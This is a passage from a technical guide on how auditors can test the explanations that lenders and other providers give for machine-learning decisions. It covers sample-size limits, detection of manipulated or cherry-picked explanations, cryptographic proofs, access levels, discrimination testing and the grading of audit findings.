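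An auditor also cannot ignore the explanations when the law requires the provider to give true reasons. Direct tests of a lender's decisions can reveal that it refuses one group more often, but they cannot show whether the reasons in a particular refusal letter were true. To check that, the auditor has to compare the letter with the model's behaviour for that applicant.

The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) takes a position between these two. It reports a proof that a provider can mislead an auditor who relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model, even when the model's predictions are public. The review treats such results as limits on what any post-hoc method can guarantee, but still considers explanation audits useful in practice.

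The argument is therefore strongest against explanations that the provider chose freely and nobody reran. Bordt and colleagues recommend models that people can read directly for those who want to give the provider no discretion. They expect such models to be harder to manipulate but knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting.

### How many cases an outsider needs

Customers who distrust a provider could pool their letters and look for contradictions. Suppose the lender tells one applicant that modest debt would have led to approval, but refused another applicant who had modest debt and the same other inputs. At least one of the two letters must be wrong. This check would work well in the loan example, because there are only eight kinds of applicant and the group would soon have a letter for each. But a model with 30 yes-or-no inputs has more than a billion kinds, so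 two customers will rarely match.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many cases such a check needs. They define a local explanation of a model f at a case x as a region R around x and a simple classifier g meant to match f within R. Anchors fit this definition directly because each claims that the decision stays the same throughout a region. LIME and gradient methods fit less directly, if their explanations are treated as linear classifiers near the case. Shapley values fall outside the definition because it is unclear which region or classifier they would correspond to.

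The local loss is the share of cases in the region that the simple classifier gets wrong:

L(x) = P( g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ is in R ).

The explainability loss is the share of all cases whose local loss reaches a limit γ, which the auditor sets:

L_γ = P( L(x) ≥ γ ).

Suppose again that 20% of the lender's applicants have both low income and high debt and 5% have only low income. The provider gives every refused applicant the rule "refuse if income is low". The region contains the 25% of applicants with low income, and the model approves one in five of them, so the local loss is 0.20. If all approved applicants receive correct rules, the explainability loss is 20% when γ is 0.10 and zero when γ is 0.25. The auditor should therefore set γ before seeing any results.

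#### The bounds

In this framework, the auditor receives a random sample of n cases with their decisions and explanations, and cannot submit additional ones. To judge one explanation, the auditor needs other cases in its region. A sample of 100 loan applicants would include about 25 with low income, and about five of those would have been approved, which is enough to expose the false rule. Smaller regions need larger samples. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use the term locality, written λ, for the share of the population in the smallest region.

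Their lower bound holds for any auditing method. For each method there is a model and a set of explanations on which the auditor's estimate of the explainability loss is wrong at least a third of the time if

n ≤ c₀ / ( ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε) ).

Here c₀ and c₁ are constants, and ε is the larger of two error tolerances: ε₁, the relative error allowed in the limit γ, and ε₂, the error allowed in the estimated share of bad explanations. The upper bound shows that one auditing method always succeeds, with high probability, with a number of cases on the order of

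1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²),

leaving out logarithmic factors. When the tolerances are small, both bounds grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ, so halving the smallest region about doubles the number of cases. The lower bound needs at least one input that varies continuously, so it does not cover the loan example.

#### Three concentric spheres

The region an explanation covers can become extremely small as the number of features grows. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the model makes one decision on the middle sphere and the opposite decision on the inner and outer ones. For a case on the outer sphere, an explanation that consists of a ball around the case and a linear classifier either errs on at least a sixth of the cases in the ball or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features.

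With 10 features, that is one case in 19,683, and with 20 features it is one in about 1.16 billion. An auditor would need about 590,000 cases with 10 features, or 35 billion with 20, to expect 30 other cases inside such a region.

The spheres are an artificial example, and many real models are easier to explain locally. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think auditors can check anchors on tabular data with few features, because the anchors method looks for large regions. In the tests by Ribeiro and colleagues, the lowest average coverage was 1.1% of cases. Even at that coverage, an auditor would need only about 2,700 random cases to get 30 inside a region on average. That is feasible for a supervisor but difficult for a group of customers.

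Passing the check is also only a minimum requirement. If a rule cites customer status when the decisions were really based on income, but matches every decision on real applicants, its local loss is zero even though the reason it gives is false. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that customers without access to the model can never guarantee that its explanations are trustworthy, and they call for third-party auditors with more access.

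### When the explanations are truthful

An auditor who can trust a model's explanations needs far fewer queries to audit it. *XAudit* proved that, with truthful counterfactuals, one query is enough to find out whether a linear classifier uses a home postcode. Yadav and colleagues also tested decision trees, for which the provider returns the chain of questions that led to each decision. In a 15-level tree trained on credit card defaults, the auditor needed 54 queries on average to discover that the tree used the customer's sex, compared with 905 when submitting random pairs that differed only in sex. The saving was smaller on forest cover data, where random testing already needed fewer than 20 queries.

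Anchors help less reliably. In the worst case they give the auditor no information beyond the decision itself, but typical anchors more than halved the number of queries needed to learn a linear model of income.

The advantage of using explanations can vanish if the provider might lie. If the provider returns correct decisions with anchors that overstate their precision, the auditor needs about 18,400 cases to estimate one anchor's precision to within a percentage point with 95% confidence, according to the inequality that Yadav and colleagues use. The direct test with random pairs needs only about 300 pairs when one pair in a hundred gets different decisions. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend testing without explanations when the provider is likely to lie, which supports Bordt and colleagues on this point. If the provider answers every query with a model other than the one it actually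 uses, the auditor cannot detect the substitution through queries alone. Yadav and colleagues suggest having a trusted third party hold the model and answer the auditor's queries.

### Detecting a misleading explanation

A provider can mislead with explanations that are individually true. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) call a counterfactual cherry-picked if another one ranks above it under the criterion the provider actually used to choose. They simulated a provider that claimed to prefer counterfactuals with the fewest changes but avoided any that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status.

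An auditor with the provider's code and random seeds found nothing wrong in the first 10 cases, but a better counterfactual existed for eight of the first 100. At that rate, a random sample of 10 cases has a 43% chance of containing no discrepancy, and an auditor needs to check 36 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Finding no discrepancies in a handful of letters is therefore weak evidence of honesty.

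Deliberate selection of explanations is much harder to detect when random seeds are missing. Hinns and colleagues compared counterfactual searches that could change any feature with searches that could not change the sensitive ones. The restricted search should need more changes on average, but in 25 of 100 paired comparisons it needed fewer, because the software stops at the first counterfactual it finds. An auditor who compares averages could not tell deliberate selection from chance. Even with complete code and seeds, an auditor cannot see alternatives that the provider tried and left out of the file. Hinns and colleagues therefore put more weight on reproducibility and standard procedures than on detection afterwards.

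Other detectors look for models built to hide the basis of their decisions from explanation software. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) describes a detector for which the auditor collects a separate sample of real cases and records the model's decisions on them. To judge whether the decision on a new case is unusual, the detector compares the case's distance to similar cases with the same decision and its distance to similar cases with the opposite decision. It raises an alarm if unusual decisions are much more common among the explanation software's made-up cases than among real ones.

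On three datasets about crime and credit, the detector caught every dishonest model without a false alarm. For SHAP, any alarm threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 would have worked. For LIME, only thresholds from 0.11 to 0.12 would have, and the researchers identified that range after seeing the scores. An auditor has to set the threshold in advance, so the LIME result is much less reassuring. The tested models also followed simple rules, whereas a real credit model may make decisions that look unusual for honest reasons.

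Some measures of explanation quality can also separate true explanations from manipulated ones. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), a measure called AXE always gave the correct explanation a better score than the manipulated ones, while another measure, PGI, sometimes did not. An auditor should run a known-answer test on such a measure before relying on it.

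### What the auditor should control

Because detection is unreliable, an auditor should make the choices that a provider could use to mislead. For Shapley values, the most important of these is the reference data, because a different comparison group can reverse the ranking of income and debt. The auditor should select the reference rows or set a rule that leaves the provider no discretion, such as using every application from the previous year.

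The random seed needs similar treatment, because it can determine which of two tied reasons the letter lists first. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), the provider commits to a secret number and the auditor then sends another. The software derives its random draws from the sum, so neither side can control the result alone.

The auditor should also run the explanation code independently and confirm that it is the version that produced the customers' letters. The auditor can confirm this by checking the code against a digest that the provider lodged with the auditor before the first decision.

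#### Choosing and hiding the cases

A provider that recognises an auditor's queries can prepare for them. In 2025, Reuters reported that Meta monitored the search terms Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements in its public ad library, ran the same searches, and deleted the advertisements before the regulators found them (cited in Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026, *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*).

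Very few false answers can change the result of an audit. If an auditor compares approval rates in two groups, the provider must change at least

(true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

answers to pass. With 400 queries split equally between the groups and a gap 0.01 above the limit, that is two answers. Direct tests of decisions, which Bordt and colleagues prefer to explanations, are therefore also open to manipulation.

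The auditor can include verification cases for which the true answer is already known. If the provider changes m of n answers, the chance of catching it with k such cases is

1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k,

where q is the chance that the provider does not recognise a verification case. With 20 unrecognisable cases among 400, the auditor has a 9.5% chance of catching two changed answers and an 88% chance of catching 40.

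Godinot and colleagues hide the audit in a larger set of cases, so a provider that wants to mislead the auditor has to change more answers. The provider answers every case in the set, and the auditor uses a cryptographic method called private information retrieval to read some of the answers without revealing which ones. Their protocol covers decisions, but an auditor could apply the same idea to explanations. The lender would produce letters for thousands of past applicants, and the auditor would recompute the explanations for a sample hidden from the lender. Letters that customers had already given the auditor could serve as verification cases.

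### Three levels of access

The auditor's access determines which of these checks are possible.

| Access | What the auditor can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions and explanations only | Contradictions between letters; local loss, if the regions are large enough | Whether the explanations are invented, when there are many features; which alternatives the provider withheld |
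| Free queries to the model | Whether a stated change reverses a decision; paired cases that differ in one attribute; the precision of a rule | Whether the model that answers is the one that decided customers' cases |
| Model, training data and code | Exact recomputation; randomisation tests; results under other settings | Whether the provider tried other settings and hid them; whether this is the model in use, unless earlier digests confirm it |

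An auditor who can query the model freely has much less of a sample-size problem, because they can create cases inside a small region instead of waiting for real ones to fall there. However, those cases may be unrealistic, and the provider may recognise them as tests.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much deeper access to a model helps auditors. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and tested whether a detector could tell a model's real answer from its answer to a different input. With predictions alone, the detector did no better than chance. It improved when it could read the network's internal layers, and the layers closest to the input helped most. For estimating the gap in average predictions between two groups, more queries and a larger detector mattered more than access to internals.

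An auditor who wants refusal rates by group might accept more queries instead of access to the model, but one who suspects that the provider substitutes answers should insist on seeing the model's internals. Goyal and colleagues trained their detectors on models for which they knew the truth, and an auditor of a real lender would rarely know it.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR access similar to that of its own employees (*An update on independent evaluators*). That same autumn, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Goyal and colleagues describe possible arrangements ranging from a few embedded evaluators with deep access to many outside auditors with less access and more independence.

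### Proving that the provider followed the declared method

Cryptography can replace some of this access when a provider refuses to reveal its model. In ExpProof, which Yadav, Laufer and colleagues built for LIME, the provider starts with a commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. For each customer, the provider sends the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret data it used. The customer's software can confirm that the explanation came from the committed model and the declared version of LIME.

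With standard LIME and small neural networks, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and occupied 13 kilobytes. A lender that refuses 10,000 people a year would need up to 250 hours of computing on a similar server, which is affordable. But the networks had only two layers of 16 units, the random forests had five or six trees, and each explanation used 300 altered copies, so these figures do not show how much computing the proofs would need for a large credit model. Converting the networks to a form that the proof software accepts also reduced their accuracy by about one percentage point.

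A valid proof rules out a swapped model and an altered calculation, but it does not show that LIME was a suitable method or that its settings fit the claim in the letter. The provider could still have trained the committed model to produce harmless-looking explanations for biased decisions. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues point out that preventing this would require a further proof of how the provider trained the model.

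## Deciding how far an explanation supports a decision

A finding is an auditor's written conclusion about whether the evidence supports a claim. Auditors need judgement to get from test results to a finding, because a provider can calculate an explanation correctly and still claim too much for it. Evaluations on real credit data and experiments with users show where providers are most likely to do this.

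### Explanation tools on real credit data

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested explanation tools on models of credit card default. The study was a joint project of Stanford's business school and FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that studies financial technology. They trained four models, ranging from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of features, on US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. Seven companies took part, and the researchers added open-source versions of SHAP and LIME.

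In one task, each tool attributed each of 3,000 refusals to four features. Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers used two indirect tests. First, they found another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four features and checked whether the model approved that person. If it did, something other than those features must have mattered. Second, they changed the four features, in the applicant's favour where possible, and counted how many refusals became approvals. The complex models in the table are a tree ensemble and the large neural network.

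| How the tool chose the four features | Similar applicants approved: complex models | Similar applicants approved: logistic regression | Refusals reversed: complex models | Refusals reversed: logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 27% | 2% | 2% |

On the complex models, LIME was only slightly better than chance. How a tool ranked its results also mattered. Some tools ranked SHAP values by absolute size, which can list a feature that counted in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusing her. With one of these tools, the complex models approved 24% of the similar applicants.

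An explanation can pass both tests even if it names a feature the model doesn't use. Suppose the model doesn't use customer status, but all of a lender's new customers have low income and none of its other customers do. A tool that attributed the loan refusal to "new customer and high debt" would pass the first test, because the model refuses everyone who matches on both. It would also pass the second, because changing both features removes the high debt, which lowers the score to 0.30 and reverses the refusal. An auditor would have to change customer status alone, and see that the score stays at 0.90, to find the error. The best SHAP tools' good results on both tests therefore don't show that every feature they named mattered.

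Good average results can't validate a particular letter. If 4% of similar applicants were approved, about 120 of 3,000 explanations are still doubtful. For the complex models, two tools that both used the largest positive SHAP values shared only 1.8 of their four reasons on average. The researchers could not test how lenders turn features into the phrases customers read, because the credit bureau required them to hide many feature names.

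In another task, companies proposed changes meant to get each applicant approved within a year. For the logistic regression, they suggested eight changes per applicant on average, and these worked for 80% of applicants. For the neural network, they suggested 137 on average, and these worked for 27%. Many of the proposed changes were larger than any the researchers had observed over a year. For about 35% of applicants, none of the features to change were among the reasons for refusal. An auditor should therefore not treat a list of supported reasons as advice on how to get approved.

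### Spotting a faulty model

An explanation may contain evidence of a fault in the model, but its reader may miss it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image models to rely on an irrelevant cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background). They confirmed this reliance by adding the cue to other images. They classed a model as faulty if adding the cue changed its answer to the associated category more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

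The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds. Some saw heatmaps, some saw how strongly predictions depended on named concepts, and some saw which training images had most influenced a prediction. A control group saw only the predictions. The researchers warned only some participants about possible irrelevant cues. The table gives median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

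| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Dependence on concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no type of explanation led people to reject the faulty model. The explanations lowered the median rating from 4 in the control group to 3, which indicates indecision. With a warning, only the concept-based explanations lowered it to 2.

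The heatmaps also raised false alarms. When an image contained the hospital tag, heatmaps for sound models often resembled the one expected from a model that relied on the tag. The similarity was between 0.41 and 0.81, where 1 means the heatmaps are identical. A bright patch over a tag is therefore a reason to add or remove the tag and rerun the model, as the researchers did to find out which models were faulty.

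*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues, and proposes a way to score any type of explanation on this ability. But a high score would not show that people notice the cue. An auditor is more likely to notice it after listing suspicious cues before looking at any explanation. For X-rays, the list would include anything that differs between hospitals, such as labels, scanners and image borders. For loans, it could include the branch or website through which people applied.

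### Fraud analysts' decisions

Explanations are also meant to help staff make better decisions. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus and colleagues (2021) tested this with three professional fraud analysts at an online retailer. The analysts reviewed real transactions for which the retailer's model gave uncertain predictions, and half were fraudulent.

| Analysts saw | Transactions | Accuracy | Share of fraud caught | Average time per decision |
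|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 s |
| Data and model score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 s |

The analysts were most accurate without help from the model. Accuracy was higher with explanations than with the score alone, but none of these differences was statistically significant. All three analysts worked through the stages in the same order, with explanations last, so practice could account for some of the improvement. The clearest benefit was speed, and most of the time saved came from showing the score.

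In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. Fraud made up 15% of the transactions, as it did in practice, and analysts could pass difficult cases to a senior colleague. They measured the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions, because approving a large fraud costs more than blocking a small purchase. The researchers used 500 transactions for each condition and added random and irrelevant explanations as controls. They found no evidence that the real explanations added anything useful.

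The experiment involved only three analysts at one retailer, so it doesn't show that explanations never help. However, a provider that presents explanations as a safeguard should have evidence that its own staff catch more errors with them. Random explanations are a good control when testing this, because they show whether any improvement comes simply from having more to read.

### What practitioners report

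Practitioners' accounts suggest that few people in a bank may be checking these explanations closely. De Palma and colleagues, the UniCredit auditors, write that banks' validators have so far focused on the models that regulators require them to validate. They consider the validators' oversight of other machine learning models for credit risk limited, which leaves more of the work to internal audit. This is the view of one bank's auditors, who have a professional interest in the importance of their role.

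Lenders told Blattner and colleagues that turning a model's output into reasons to put in a letter involves complex analysis and judgement. Some reasons come from outside the model. For example, a lender may refuse everyone with a recorded bankruptcy, whatever their score. A faithful explanation of the score would then give a false reason for the refusal, so an auditor should first establish that the score decided the case.

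### Discrimination

A zero or near-zero attribution for a protected attribute is weak evidence against discrimination, because the model may use other inputs that are correlated with the attribute. Suppose the lender's model refuses applicants who have both low income and high debt, and that 30% of women and 10% of men have both. Sex is not an input to the model, so its interventional Shapley value is zero for every applicant, even though the model refuses women at three times the rate of men.

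Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, compare what explanations can show with the definitions of discrimination in EU law. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying a seemingly neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. Vale and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods only approximate a model and cannot guarantee the insights they produce, so organisations should not rely on them alone to ensure fair outcomes. They still consider the methods useful in many cases, and think the law is inadequate for algorithmic decisions.

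Their conclusion holds even when an explanation is exact. The zero for sex in the loan example is correct, but it does not measure the difference in refusal rates, which a direct test would.

| Question | Direct test | Result for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use the attribute itself? | Change only the attribute and rerun the model | No, because sex is not an input |
| Can other inputs stand in for it? | Try to predict the attribute from the model's inputs | Partly: 75% of applicants with both problems are women, compared with 50% overall |
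| Do outcomes differ between groups? | Compare refusal rates | Yes: 30% and 10% |
| Does the model make more mistakes about one group? | Compare predictions with later repayment | Unknown for refused applicants, who received no loan to repay |
| Would another model reduce the difference? | Search for alternatives that predict about as well | Unknown until the lender tries |

The auditor should report refusal rates with a margin of error. In a sample of 100 women and 100 men with these refusal rates, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 9 to 31 percentage points. *Empirical Fairness in Credit Scoring* describes a framework that treats fairness as a formal hypothesis test and reports that methods for detecting stand-ins have spread from academic papers to fair lending examinations. Auditors can also run a model on different hypothetical populations before anyone uses it.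 *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022), a short paper from the FinRegLab project, discusses such "discrimination stress testing".

A difference in outcomes does not by itself prove unlawful discrimination, since the lender may be able to justify its criteria. But the lender does need to justify them, and an auditor who relied on the zero attribution would have missed this.

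#### Removing the inputs that an explanation blames

An explanation can show which inputs contribute most to a difference between groups, and a lender may respond by removing them. Suppose the lender removes income and gives all high-debt applicants their average score as a group, 0.64. It would then refuse 45% of women and 25% of men. The difference would still be 20 percentage points, and the lender would refuse more women and more men than before.

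Blattner and colleagues found a similar problem in the FinRegLab data. Removing the features that tools had identified as sources of disparities generally made the complex models less accurate and improved fairness little or not at all. Automated searches for models that were both accurate and fair did better. With a cut-off of 20% predicted default, the starting tree ensembles approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of others. The fairest alternatives from three searches raised minority approval rates by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points. These models also approved more minority applicants who later defaulted, so a lender still has to decide how much extra risk to accept.

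The end of the effects test in Regulation B gives US lenders less legal reason to run such searches, though mortgage lenders may still need them.

#### Public-sector algorithms

ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, using both an explanation and an outcome test. The explanation, a linear model of the scores, could not establish whether COMPAS used race. The outcome test compared how often COMPAS wrongly rated Black and white defendants as high-risk, which required only the scores and later criminal records. It provided evidence of unequal errors regardless of which inputs COMPAS used, although people still disagree about which measure of fairness should apply.

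Public auditors can follow the same order, first comparing outcomes between groups and then using explanations to look for the inputs behind any difference. Beckstrom describes group-based fairness as requiring a model to treat different groups similarly, and warns that a model will learn any disparities in its training data.

### Four grades of finding

Auditors can grade each claim separately with four standard wordings:

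- **Supported:** the claim passed every test it needs, on the model and threshold that produced the decision.
- **Supported with stated limits:** the claim holds for a particular comparison group, population or date, which the finding names.
- **Not supported:** a necessary test failed, or the evidence fits a conflicting claim equally well.
- **Could not be tested:** the auditor lacked the necessary access, data or outcomes.

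The weakest result on any necessary test determines the grade, so stability can't make up for a failed faithfulness test. If an auditor could not test a claim because the provider withheld access, the auditor should give that reason in the finding and recommend against relying on the claim until it has been tested.

The table applies these grades to the applicant whom the lender refused at 0.90. It uses the lender's explanation record, with the 2025 applications as reference data.

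| Claim | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Low income and high debt together led to refusal | The score is 0.30 with either problem alone and 0.90 with both; the threshold is 0.50 | Supported |
| Low income was the main reason | Removing either problem lowers the score by 0.60 | Not supported |
| Lower debt would have led to approval | The score is 0.30 with debt of €10,000 or less | Supported |
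| Low income and high debt contributed 0.25 each | The auditor recomputed the Shapley values and got the same result | Supported with stated limits: compared with the 2025 applicants, and with the joint effect split equally |
| Lower debt will lead to approval next year | Nobody can run next year's model | Could not be tested |

The evidence that the problems caused the refusal "together" comes from rerunning the model. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) points out that existing explanation techniques cannot directly identify interactions between features in complex models. The applicant's Shapley values alone could not support the claim, because a model that added 0.40 for each problem could have the same values and would refuse people with only one problem.

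A provider could still choose a reference group that makes low income look like the main reason. But the claim in the letter doesn't refer to such a group, and removing either problem had the same effect in the reruns.

The letter also needs to say how much lower the applicant's debt would have to be. She owes €13,000, and the model treats anything above €10,000 as high debt. Repaying €1,000 would have left her score at 0.90, so a letter that mentioned only "lower debt" could mislead her, even though the auditor supports the claim in the table.

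A written finding could read as follows:

> On 12 October 2026, refusal model 3.1 scored the applicant 0.90, and the lender refused her because the score was above the threshold of 0.50. The audit team reran the model with every combination of income and debt. Low income alone and high debt alone each gave a score of 0.30. This evidence supports the statement that the two together led to the refusal, but not that low income was the main reason, because removing either one lowers the score equally. The lender would have approved her that day if her debt had been €10,000 or less, with no other change. The lender should delete "main reason" from the letter and name both problems.

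This finding covers one letter, so the auditor needs a random sample to reach a conclusion about all of the lender's letters. If 60 randomly chosen letters contain no false reasons, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all letters contain one. If the sample does contain a false reason, the auditor should find out whether it came from the model, the explanation software or the letter template, because a fault in a template may affect thousands of customers.

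### What to recommend

The auditor should recommend a simpler model when the law requires individual reasons and the provider repeatedly fails to produce ones that the evidence supports. According to De Palma and colleagues, the European Banking Authority gave similar advice in 2023, when it told banks that use machine learning to set regulatory capital to avoid unnecessary complexity. The auditor should ask for a comparison of the two models on the provider's own data, because simplicity doesn't guarantee better explanations or fairer outcomes. In the FinRegLab evaluation, the best SHAP tools identified reasons at least as well in the complex models as in the logistic regression, and the complex models generally did better on both accuracy and disparities.

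Direct outcome tests are necessary when the claim concerns discrimination or the soundness of the whole model, and better explanations can't replace them. If the provider has no data on the relevant groups or on repayment, the auditor should recommend collecting it where the law allows, and grade the claim "could not be tested" until then.

**Human review** suits unusual cases in which a person can find relevant facts missing from the model's data, such as an applicant's recent move to a better-paid job. The reviewer needs enough time and the authority to reverse the decision. The European Banking Authority also expects staff who override a model to understand it properly. Review is a weak remedy if the reviewer sees only the score and a chart, since the fraud analysts did no better with those than with the transaction data alone.

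Before relying on human review, the provider should test it with and without the explanations on past cases with known outcomes, in the same mix that reviewers normally see. Detecting an improvement in accuracy from 50% to 60% with 80% probability takes about 385 cases in each condition, assuming the cases are independent. The provider should spread the cases over several reviewers, vary the order of the conditions and count serious mistakes separately. If reviewers catch no more errors with the explanations than without them, the provider should stop describing the explanations as a safeguard.
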